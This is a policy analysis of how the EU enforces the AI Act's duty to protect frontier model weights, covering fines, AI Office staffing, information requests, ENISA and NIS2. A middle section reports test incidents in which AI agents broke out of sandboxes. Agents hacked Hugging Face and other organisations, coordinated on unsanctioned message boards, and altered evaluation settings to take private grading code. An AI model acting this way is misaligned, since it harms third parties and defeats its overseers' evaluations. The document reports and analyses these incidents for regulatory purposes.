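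A recital can't fill the gap in Article 93 by adding an article to a list that names two others. The recital on enforcement, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, does state that compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through requests for measures, without excluding Article 55. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise lists risk mitigation measures among the Commission's powers over providers that fail to comply with the rules on systemic risk. Even with the gap, the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 itself, and the company would have to improve its security to avoid another fine. But enforcement is slower and less precise this way, which is a serious drawback when thieves could copy the weights in the meantime.

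### How large could a fine be?

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for any provider with a turnover above EUR 500 million.

The maximum fine for a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion is 3%, or EUR 600 million. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 200 million, 3% would be only EUR 6 million, so the maximum is EUR 15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. Christoph puts the maximum for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than EUR 9 billion. The equivalent maximum under the Digital Services Act is 6% of turnover.

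The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider, intentionally or negligently, has:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access for an evaluation.

The first ground covers breaches of the cybersecurity duty, even if nothing has been stolen. A company that knew of a serious flaw and left it unfixed for a year could be negligent even if no attacker found it. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company made under the Code.

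Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing information or access as for inadequate protection, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover, or EUR 7.5 million, for refusal. With a 1% cap, a provider with a turnover of EUR 20 billion would risk EUR 200 million by refusing an evaluation and EUR 600 million if the evaluation exposed inadequate protection. A provider that knew its protection was inadequate might therefore choose to refuse.

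Article 101 doesn't expressly authorise periodic penalty payments for model providers, although it refers to them when describing how to set amounts. The AI Office can impose these payments, which build up until a company cooperates, for AI systems under its exclusive competence, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75c AI Act Non-compliance, fines and periodic penalty payments*. PPC Land gives the limit as 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 2.7 million a day for a company with annual turnover of EUR 20 billion. Daily payments would be a more useful tool when a company keeps postponing a security fix.

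Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company can also request access to the Commission's file. Article 94 adds procedural rights from the EU's law on product inspections, such as the right to know the reasons for a decision. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

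The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. This helps when a theft is discovered late. If a company fixed a flaw in January 2028 and its stolen weights appeared online in 2032, the Commission could still fine it until January 2033. Formal steps such as a request for documents restart the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

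### Does the AI Office have enough security experts?

Two staffing figures reported in 2026 seem to conflict. In the spring, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported a parliamentary reply from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

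The figure of 140 covers the whole office, including staff who don't supervise advanced models. The other two figures probably describe the same unit, or nearly the same one. Staff may have left between spring and July, or one count may have included people the other left out. Either way, roughly 40 people were available to supervise the most advanced models.

The number of staff with security expertise is not public. Virkkunen said that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", which suggests that more than a few have it. She was answering a question that followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, so some of them may specialise in measuring how well models can hack. That is a different job from checking whether a company has configured its encryption keys correctly or inspecting a data centre.

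The workload is large even for capable staff. If the Code's safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 providers, as its lead drafters assumed, 36 people would mean about seven per provider with 5 providers and between two and three with 15. The same people also have to assess biological risks, loss of control and every other systemic risk. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act was larger and included people with years of experience in competition cases. He cites a report in which Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

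The Commission's 2024 plan for the office also included a lead scientific adviser to ensure the scientific quality of model evaluations. The adviser could insist that the office test important security claims instead of relying on written assurances. But the adviser would be only one person, and others would have to do the testing.

Outside experts could fill part of the gap. In its July 2026 action plan, the Commission also promised criteria for independent evaluators and an EU evaluation capacity "that must include cybersecurity", planned for 2027. The plan describes this as a way to assess models and the measures that limit their risks. It may help the EU learn much more about what models can do to other people's networks, but it seems unlikely to test the networks where developers keep the models' weights.

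## What have the first enforcement steps shown?

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Some of the questions were about model theft. By early December, it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke out of their tests, and was assessing the replies. It doesn't appear to have evaluated a model, ordered a security measure or fined anyone under these powers.

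### The August requests

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the EU wanted to make sure that developers had good cybersecurity and protected their models' physical infrastructure well, the two parts of the duty in Article 55(1)(d). She was most interested in how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model, so the Commission is asking about models copying themselves out of developers' systems as well as theft by spies and criminals.

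The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they respond to recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The second question may be more relevant to theft than the first, because evaluators' access to a model reveals little about the protection of its weights. The French article uses *sécurité*, which can mean safety or security, so the question about recommendations may cover reports of security flaws.

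Virkkunen did not name the companies that received these questions, but confirmed that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She said the Commission had not questioned every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them.

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

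Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described two sets of requests, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency, according to Cornelißen. Virkkunen gave the figure of 30 companies for the copyright requests, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. The Commission has not published the number of companies that had to explain how they protect their weights.

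The fullest account from the providers' side is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU. He writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have spent the first year drafting their documentation and either signing the Code or complying with its chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm benefits if companies find the requests demanding, but he had a close view of them, and he describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative".

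### What if a company doesn't answer?

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The term comes from EU competition law, where a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for giving a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, and can then fine the company for not answering. The Digital Services Act has the same two steps.

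Euractiv describes a similar procedure for the AI Act. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The Act itself seems stricter. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request for information and doesn't require the Commission to ask twice. Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen had also told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would become "mandatory" in August 2026. The Commission would probably still send a second request before fining anyone, because a fine would then be easier to defend in court.

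A company may risk more by answering carelessly than by answering late. For example, if a developer writes that it encrypts all stored weights but has so far done so in only two of its three data centres, the Commission could fine it for the incorrect answer without making a second request.

The requests also prepare the way for evaluations of compliance, which the AI Office can start only after asking for information.

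### The incidents behind the pressure

The requests followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly broke into computer systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

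In a separate incident that month, OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers. According to OpenAI, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of others to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

Stanciuc reports that, according to Anthropic, a Claude model attacked three outside organisations during testing. The company blamed a misconfiguration that had left the test connected to the internet. Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers whose models were involved in hacking incidents. Huxiu reports that Meta's model, Muse Spark, also broke into outside systems during an evaluation.

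Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. The company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Researchers also described a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Graz case was minor compared with the Hugging Face break-in, but it involved a website inside the EU.

### Which incidents concern the cybersecurity duty?

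Of these incidents, only the one on OpenAI's research computers clearly concerns how a developer protects its own infrastructure. The agents gained unauthorized access and took private code. It would have been a security breach if an employee had done this, and the Code treats models as possible insiders too.

There is no public sign that the agents reached any weights. Whether they could have depends on how OpenAI separates its research computers from its weight storage, which outsiders can't see. Besides theft, another concern is that agents that can change evaluation settings may be able to make a model look safer than it is. If the scores are also used in training, the agents could influence the next version's weights without access to the files.

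The other incidents mainly concern harm to other organisations, so they fit better under Article 55(1)(b), on assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and under the duty to report serious incidents. Hugging Face's security also failed, but the cybersecurity duty does not make OpenAI responsible for securing Hugging Face's servers.

These break-ins are arguably still evidence about the developers' own security, because the agents first had to get past the limits of a test environment, and the Code lists sandboxing among its security measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises how 40 experts convened by the UN assessed the Hugging Face breach. They concluded that the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". A company that neglects these practices in its test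 environment may also neglect them elsewhere.

In a typical set-up, however, the model's weights stay on one group of servers while the commands that the model writes run on a separate machine. An agent that breaks out of the second machine can attack other people's computers over the internet, but the model itself has not escaped, because its weights have not moved. The developer may protect the servers that hold the weights far better than a disposable test machine. The break-ins are therefore a good reason to ask how a developer protects its weights, but weak evidence that the protection is poor.

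More worryingly, Huxiu reports that security experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May but let training continue. If that is right, the company failed to act on a problem it had detected. The same mistake could undermine the protection of weights, because a safeguard such as an output cap helps only if someone responds to the alarm.

### OpenAI's reports and the Commission's warning

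Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had also submitted an incident report about the Graz wiki. The reporting duty has therefore produced at least some information, but it relies on the company to report, and the public knows little about how promptly or fully OpenAI did so.

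Regnier would not say when the report on the wiki had arrived. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents promptly, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The report may still have been on time, since OpenAI could have told the Commission before it confirmed the wiki publicly. It is also unclear whether using a wiki as a message board counts as a serious incident. Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take, which may have been a hint that the Commission wanted more detail.

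At a press briefing on 11 September, he said it was "high time" for these providers to get their advanced models under control. He then listed the Commission's powers, up to recalling a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

The warning had little direct bearing on the summer's events. Huxiu describes the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face as still in internal testing, and a company can't recall a model it hasn't released. The Commission could restrict OpenAI's products on the market, but it would need to connect them to a breach of the Act. There is no public sign that it has prepared to restrict or recall any model.

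### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, the Commission would not say whether it had sent OpenAI or Anthropic a formal request. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Virkkunen had named both companies in an interview with European news agencies.

Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews. This is the office's first major case and one of the few public signs of how well its informal approach works. What the documents lacked isn't public, so the missing information may have concerned the hacking incidents more than the companies' general security.

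OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not receive the August security questions. Virkkunen said at the time that the Commission had left out some providers with whom it was in close dialogue, and in September the Commission said it was in close contact with both companies. Huxiu lists both as recipients, but also notes that the Commission never published a full list.

This matters because the October questions, as the Commission describes them, were different. European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the AI Office asked the two companies about:

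- all instances in which their models had breached containment
- whether the EU was affected
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

Answers to the first question should include the incident on OpenAI's research computers and any similar cases that the companies have not made public. The second question is relevant to whether the Commission can act at all, because there is a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing. The third covers only the security changes made because of the incidents. A company could answer all three fully without explaining how it would stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its weights.

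The AI Office may have asked about that as well. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which closely matches the August topics. Constantin links the speech to the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received. But Virkkunen did not name the companies, so it is uncertain whether these two developers, whose model weights are among the most valuable, have had to answer formal questions about theft.

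The scientific panel contributed some of the October questions after its special meeting on the 9th. News that the two companies had received requests broke the same day, so the office may have sent more than one round. The panel's cybersecurity specialists may know what to ask about access controls or encryption keys, but the Commission has not said whether they will see the answers.

Virkkunen also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The leading Chinese developers have not signed the Code, so a formal request could be the AI Office's best source of information about their security. But it is unclear whether these requests concerned security or only copyright.

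In the same interview, Virkkunen warned that powerful models could fall into the hands of terrorists, the kind of harm the cybersecurity duty is meant to prevent. She presented this as a future risk and said current risks mainly concerned cybersecurity. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she considered the existing rules perfectly adequate to deal with rogue agents. That is a confident claim, given that the Commission had not yet used any of its stronger powers and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

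### Replies received, and proceedings that may follow

The companies had replied by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both and could open them that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

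Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found a breach, and the proceedings might have little to do with model weights. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment, which would fall under point (b) of Article 55(1). The Commission could find that OpenAI broke that rule without examining how the company stores its models.

If the Commission wants to enforce the cybersecurity duty, the break-in on OpenAI's research computers is the clearest place to start. It could ask which systems the agents reached, what stopped them from going further and whether the weights were on the same network. OpenAI could reply that the Act does not cover models in testing. That defence would be weaker if those computers also held weights or code for a model already on the EU market, because the duty to protect that model's infrastructure would apply regardless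 of what attacked it.

### What remains unpublished

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission appears to have published no finding on how well any developer protects its model weights. It has also not published the letters, the answers or a list of the companies that received the security questions. There are good reasons to keep the answers confidential.

The Commission could safely publish more than it has. It could say how many companies had to explain their protection against theft, and how many answered on time. It could also say whether it asked for evidence, such as red-team results, or only for descriptions of security measures.

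## What can ENISA and national cybersecurity authorities do?

Most public officials in Europe who know how to keep intruders out of a data centre work for national cybersecurity authorities, not the Commission. The AI Act gives neither those authorities nor ENISA any power over how a developer guards its model weights. But ENISA can advise the AI Office, and national authorities supervise some of the data centres that hold copies of the weights.

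### ENISA's role under the AI Act

ENISA has a permanent seat on the advisory forum, which Article 67 of the AI Act sets up to give the Commission and the AI Board technical advice. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three European standards bodies also have permanent seats. The other members come from industry, civil society and universities. The forum can write an opinion if the Commission or the Board asks for one, so ENISA could comment there on draft guidance about weight security, but it would have no more formal say than a trade association. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a set of AI Office slides by Jugel, describes the forum's job as "stakeholder input".

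The 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which sets ENISA's mandate, does not let the agency supervise companies either. ENISA advises on policy, runs exercises, drafts certification schemes and serves as secretariat for the national teams that respond to cyber incidents. It also helps member states "who wish to request it" to handle incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page. If someone stole model weights from a data centre in Portugal, the Portuguese authorities could ask ENISA for help, but ENISA couldn't step in without a request or demand the data centre's logs.

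ENISA could be more useful advising the AI Office privately. Pisonero Hernández reports that ENISA supports DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office. An ENISA specialist could read a developer's answer about encryption keys and point out what the developer left unexplained. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover everyone involved in applying the Act, so they don't seem to rule out sharing those answers with ENISA. But it isn't public whether the AI Office has shared any.

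### Would the new Cybersecurity Act change this?

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 one. Under the proposal, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats and help victims of ransomware, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*. It would also run a single entry point for incident reports, but none of these tasks would let it inspect a model developer.

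w.media's *European Commission proposes new cybersecurity package to strengthen ICT supply chains* describes the package as enhancing ENISA's "oversight of cross-border entities", which sounds like a supervisory power. More likely it means that ENISA would help national supervisors coordinate when a company operates in several countries. Even on the broader reading, it would concern companies that fall under NIS2, the EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, and not AI developers as such.

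Certification may matter more. The proposal would let an organisation certify its overall security, while the current law covers only products, services and processes. Such a certificate could give the AI Office some outside evidence about a developer's whole network, though certification would generally be voluntary and has no legal effect under Article 55. A scheme could also take a long time to develop. The Commission asked ENISA for a cloud services certification scheme in 2019, and governments were still arguing about it when the new proposal came out. To avoid similar delays, the proposal would generally give ENISA one year to draft a scheme, as the National Law Review explains.

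The new law is still some way off. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2026), a progress report from May, records that member states generally support a stronger ENISA but have doubts about the details. Governments asked for clarification of the early alerts and the ransomware helpdesk. Several questioned the cost of each sending two national experts to the agency, and several asked the Council's lawyers to examine whether the proposal has the right legal basis. The Parliament provisionally plans a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March, according to *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

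The Commission wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, so that critical infrastructure could exclude suppliers with ties to them. According to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), member states dropped this in early December for fear of Chinese retaliation, and regulators will look at individual companies instead. An intelligence service can get into a data centre through a server or network switch from a compromised supplier. The revised approach could still keep such equipment out, but it will take more work because officials will have to make the case against each supplier separately.

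### The access blueprint and the testing platform

The Commission's July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI gives ENISA several new tasks. Two of them directly involve the most advanced models, and both were due in the last quarter of 2026.

ENISA is to work with the Commission on a "blueprint" for access to models with strong hacking abilities. Developers have been releasing such models to selected organisations first, and the Commission complains that they often don't explain how they choose them. The blueprint would set out criteria for European applicants, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. It would also say what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. It would create no new obligations for developers, so Anthropic or OpenAI could ignore it.

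The blueprint's security criteria apply to the organisations that receive access. They would help ensure that a hospital or power company doesn't let criminals use its account, but they wouldn't show how well the developer protects the weights.

ENISA's other job is to work with the Commission's Joint Research Centre to set up a secure platform where European organisations can test AI for tasks such as finding software flaws and responding to attacks. It will include "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an AI model can attack or defend without touching real systems. Participants will bring their own access keys, pay their own costs and choose their testing methods, while ENISA will decide who gets in and combine the results. An access key lets a participant send requests to a model that normally stays on servers run by the developer or its cloud provider, so the platform would not need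 a copy of the weights.

The plan also states that the platform is "not aimed to evaluate general-purpose AI models for compliance with the AI Act". A footnote explains that testing whether an AI is useful for defence requires different skills and resources from assessing a model's risks and its developer's safeguards. The separate EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 is responsible for assessing those risks and safeguards. A power company could therefore use the platform to learn that a model is excellent at finding vulnerabilities in its network, but the AI Office would not learn from this whether the developer's own network is secure.

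Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the EU's AI cybersecurity plan as mostly recommendations that depend on negotiated access to American models. ENISA's own attempts to get such access are an example of this dependence.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations, mainly American ones at first, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. ENISA wasn't among them. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the Parliament and ENISA that month, citing short notice.

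LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a model with similar abilities. He said the idea was to make sure European institutions and infrastructure "are properly defended". That purpose is reasonable, but it concerns Europe's defences, not OpenAI's.

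At the start of June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for early users. The two sides then had to agree on terms, and their talks largely concerned the EU's own security. They discussed "secure access" on the European side, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that they also discussed how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while European bodies used the model.

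Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced model. The order probably delayed ENISA's access rather than ending it, because an ENISA official had confirmed earlier in June that the agency had no active access yet, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) therefore probably overstates the effect when it says ENISA "was cut off".

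The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. ENISA also had GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI released it, and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). It did not get Anthropic's newer version, Mythos 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Nobody has said which safeguards were switched on in the version ENISA received.

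ENISA has both models because two companies agreed to provide them. The Commission can demand access to a model under Article 92. The Next Web presented ENISA's access as an early example of Article 55 at work, but that article contains duties for developers.

### Why access to a model reveals little about its weights

When ENISA gives Mythos 5 a task, the request normally goes to servers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners operates. The model runs there, and ENISA gets back text. That text would be the same if another copy of the weights were stored on an unencrypted laptop, so ENISA doesn't learn from using the model who can log in to the servers, how many copies of the weights exist or whether anyone would notice a large download.

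One partial exception is that a model's answers can leak a little information about its weights. In 2024, researchers recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending well-chosen requests. ENISA could check whether today's interfaces still leak this way. But one layer is a small part of a model, and an attacker who wanted the rest would do better to break into the developer's systems.

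ENISA's tests could also help indirectly, by showing how dangerous a stolen model would be. If adequacy depends on risk, the AI Office needs to know this before it can decide how well the developer should protect the model. For example, if ENISA found that Mythos 5 could break into well-defended hospitals without help, the office would have good reason to ask whether Anthropic's Security Goal covers foreign intelligence services. It would still need other evidence to find out whether Anthropic meets that goal.

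### National authorities can ask the Commission to act

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, which includes the cybersecurity duty. So a national authority can't use the Act to order a developer to encrypt its weights or to fine it for failing to do so.

The national bodies with a formal role under the Act are the market surveillance authorities, which mainly supervise AI systems such as CV-sorting tools. They have two ways to involve the AI Office when a problem lies in the underlying model:

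- Under Article 88(2), they can ask the Commission to use its powers over model providers, if this is necessary and proportionate to help them do their own job.
- Under Article 75(3), an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it can't get information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

Both routes are tied to the authority's own tasks, so they are poorly suited to theft. Stealing a copy of a model doesn't make a bank's credit-scoring tool less accurate, so the authority that supervises the tool would struggle to explain why it needs to know about the theft. But if it suspected that someone had altered the model's weights to make the tool reject certain applicants, it would have a strong case for asking how the developer protects them. However, the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

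The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, as its main authority for the AI Act, rather than the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency. The BSI's powers over data centres come from a different law.

### The indirect route through NIS2

NIS2 dates from 2022 and doesn't mention AI models. It requires organisations in 18 sectors, from energy and health to digital infrastructure, to manage their cybersecurity risks. Digital infrastructure includes companies that provide cloud computing and data centre services, generally if they have at least 50 employees or more than EUR 10 million in annual turnover.

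The directive's preamble excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so a bank with its own server room doesn't count as a data centre provider. A developer that keeps its models in its own building might claim the same exclusion. But most developers rent space or servers for at least some of their models, and the directive still covers the companies they rent from.

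A cloud or data centre company falls under the jurisdiction of the member state where it has its "main establishment", which is not necessarily where its data centres are. This is normally the state where it mostly makes its decisions about managing cybersecurity risk. If it makes those decisions outside the EU, its main establishment is in the member state where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees. A company with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers services, and that state has jurisdiction.

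The powers go well beyond anything the AI Act provides for models. For large companies in these sectors, which NIS2 calls "essential entities", a national authority can:

- inspect premises, including through random checks
- order regular security audits, or a special one after a serious incident
- scan systems for weaknesses
- demand documents, data and the results of earlier audits.

The national authority can also give binding instructions, which the Commission finds hard to do for the cybersecurity duty. The maximum fine must be at least EUR 10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For medium-sized companies, the authority normally acts only once it has some sign that they have broken the rules.

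NIS2 also requires faster reporting. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours, while the Code gives a developer five days for an initial report on stolen weights. Under a 2024 implementing regulation, compromised physical access to a data centre can be enough for an incident to count as significant. A national authority might therefore hear of a break-in before the AI Office does. NIS2 doesn't require the authority to tell the AI Office, and the data centre's operator may not know that the servers held model weights.

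Authorities can't use these powers on companies until they are in national law, and some countries have been slow to put them there. By May 2026, 21 of the 27 member states had passed NIS2 laws, according to figures that LaCasse cites. In July the Commission announced that it would take Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*). Ireland's delay matters especially because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin.

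### An American model in a German data centre

Suppose a developer in San Francisco trains a model in Texas and offers it to European customers. It runs a copy on servers near Frankfurt to give them faster answers. The servers belong to an American cloud company with its main EU establishment in Dublin, and the building belongs to a large German data centre operator.

| Authority | What it can examine | What it can't reach |
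|---|---|---|
| BSI | The building operator's doors, visitor records, cameras and own networks | The cloud company's systems, unless the Irish authority asks for help |
| Irish authority, once national law gives it the powers | How the cloud company controls its administrators, detects intruders and separates customers | The developer's own accounts, staff and encryption keys |
| AI Office | The developer's documents, and the model, perhaps including the hosting servers | The building, without the owner's consent |

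On its own authority, the BSI could therefore check whether outsiders can physically reach the servers, but not whether the cloud company's administrators can copy what is on them. The Irish authority could ask the BSI to inspect the servers on its behalf. Under NIS2, the BSI could refuse only on limited grounds, for example if the request were disproportionate or would harm Germany's essential security interests.

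Even a joint inspection would not cover the developer's responsibilities. If the developer uses confidential computing, neither the cloud company nor an inspector working through it can read the weights. That is good security, but it also means that inspectors would see little of the developer's own work, such as who holds the keys and how it approves access. They could confirm that the cloud company offers confidential computing, but they'd have to take the developer's word that its own setup was correct.

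European authorities have less access to the parts in the United States, which include the training cluster in Texas where the first copy of the weights was created, any backups, the researchers' laptops, and the staff who could be bribed. The AI Office can ask for documents about all of these, but no European authority can enter the premises without American consent.

NIS2 may also apply to the developer itself. The directive defines cloud computing broadly enough to include software that customers use over the internet, and a developer that sells access to a model on shared servers arguably provides such a service. The developer would then have to secure all the systems it uses to provide the service, including those outside Europe, and a national authority could demand audit results for them. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have subsidiaries in Dublin, that authority might well be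 Irish.

The argument is plausible but untested. The definition requires that customers can manage a pool of computing resources on demand, and someone who asks a chatbot a question doesn't manage any servers. The argument is stronger for a developer that also rents out computing power, as Paris-based Mistral does through Mistral Compute. Mistral is probably the only leading developer whose own premises a European cybersecurity authority could enter under NIS2, provided that French law gives the French authority the necessary powers. Even then, the inspection would be about Mistral's cloud business, and anything it revealed about the weights would be incidental.

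### What the BSI, ANSSI and INESIA do on frontier AI

The German and French cybersecurity authorities, the BSI and ANSSI, have both worked on AI security for years, mostly by writing guidance. The BSI publishes criteria that auditors use to check cloud services, and in 2021 it added a set for AI cloud services. ANSSI's 2024 recommendations for generative AI cover systems from training to everyday use, and include the theft of a model's parameters among the attacks to prepare for. In 2025 the two agencies published joint advice on applying zero trust to systems built on language models.

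This work would help a company that wants to run a chatbot safely. It is less useful for judging a frontier developer, because it doesn't set a level of protection for model weights that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal. It also isn't binding on developers under the AI Act. An auditor or the AI Office could still use it to ask good questions about a rented data centre.

INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, is closer to the British AI Security Institute in subject, though not in structure. The French government set it up in early 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. ANSSI is a member, along with the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The government's secretariat for defence and national security steers INESIA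 jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise department.

INESIA studies risks to national security and evaluates how AI models perform. It has no regulatory powers, so a developer can refuse it access. Its main advantage is having both people who test AI models and people who defend government networks. The AI Office has to assemble the same combination from a much smaller staff. But however good its experts are, INESIA faces the same limit as ENISA if it tests a model through an ordinary interface.

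### National security stays with the member states

Under the EU's founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act does not affect their national security powers, and under NIS2 a government doesn't have to hand over information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

This is a bigger obstacle for the cybersecurity duty than for most EU rules, because the hardest question is whether a developer can stop a state attacker. Most of the people who know how such attackers operate and which companies they target work for national intelligence services, and the AI Office cannot demand documents from those services as it can from a developer.

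National authorities have their own reasons to withhold information. If one of them learned how a foreign service breaks into data centres, telling 26 other governments and the Commission could reveal its source. The authority might also want to use the technique itself. France and Germany may share such information with each other or with the United States before they share it with an EU body.

The Code lets developers redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it. If American agencies help a developer protect its weights against Chinese or Russian intelligence, the AI Office may therefore be unable to see the most important details of that protection. The Commerce Department's order in June also showed that the American government is willing to restrict foreign access to a model at short notice.

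A national authority can still help a developer privately. If ANSSI learned that a foreign intelligence service was trying to get into Mistral's network, it could warn the company the same day and send people to help, without needing any power under the AI Act or having to tell the AI Office.

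## Who in the EU could test defences against a state attacker?

No EU body could run a realistic test alone today. The AI Office has legal powers over developers, national governments know the most about how foreign intelligence services break in, and private security firms have much of the skill needed to imitate those services. The EU already combines legal powers, government knowledge and private skill in its tests of large banks, and that procedure is probably the best template for testing AI developers. For now, a test would need the developer's consent, because no EU law clearly requires an AI company to undergo one.

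### What a realistic test needs

The testers need permission, because breaking into a company's network is a crime throughout the EU unless the owner agrees or a law allows it. If a developer rents its servers, the cloud company has to agree too.

Testers also need access. An intelligence service can spend a year getting one of its people hired, but testers rarely have that long. The developer can save them time by giving them an ordinary engineer's account and asking how close they can get to the weights from there. Some testing has to happen on site, because a spy could also plug a device into a server.

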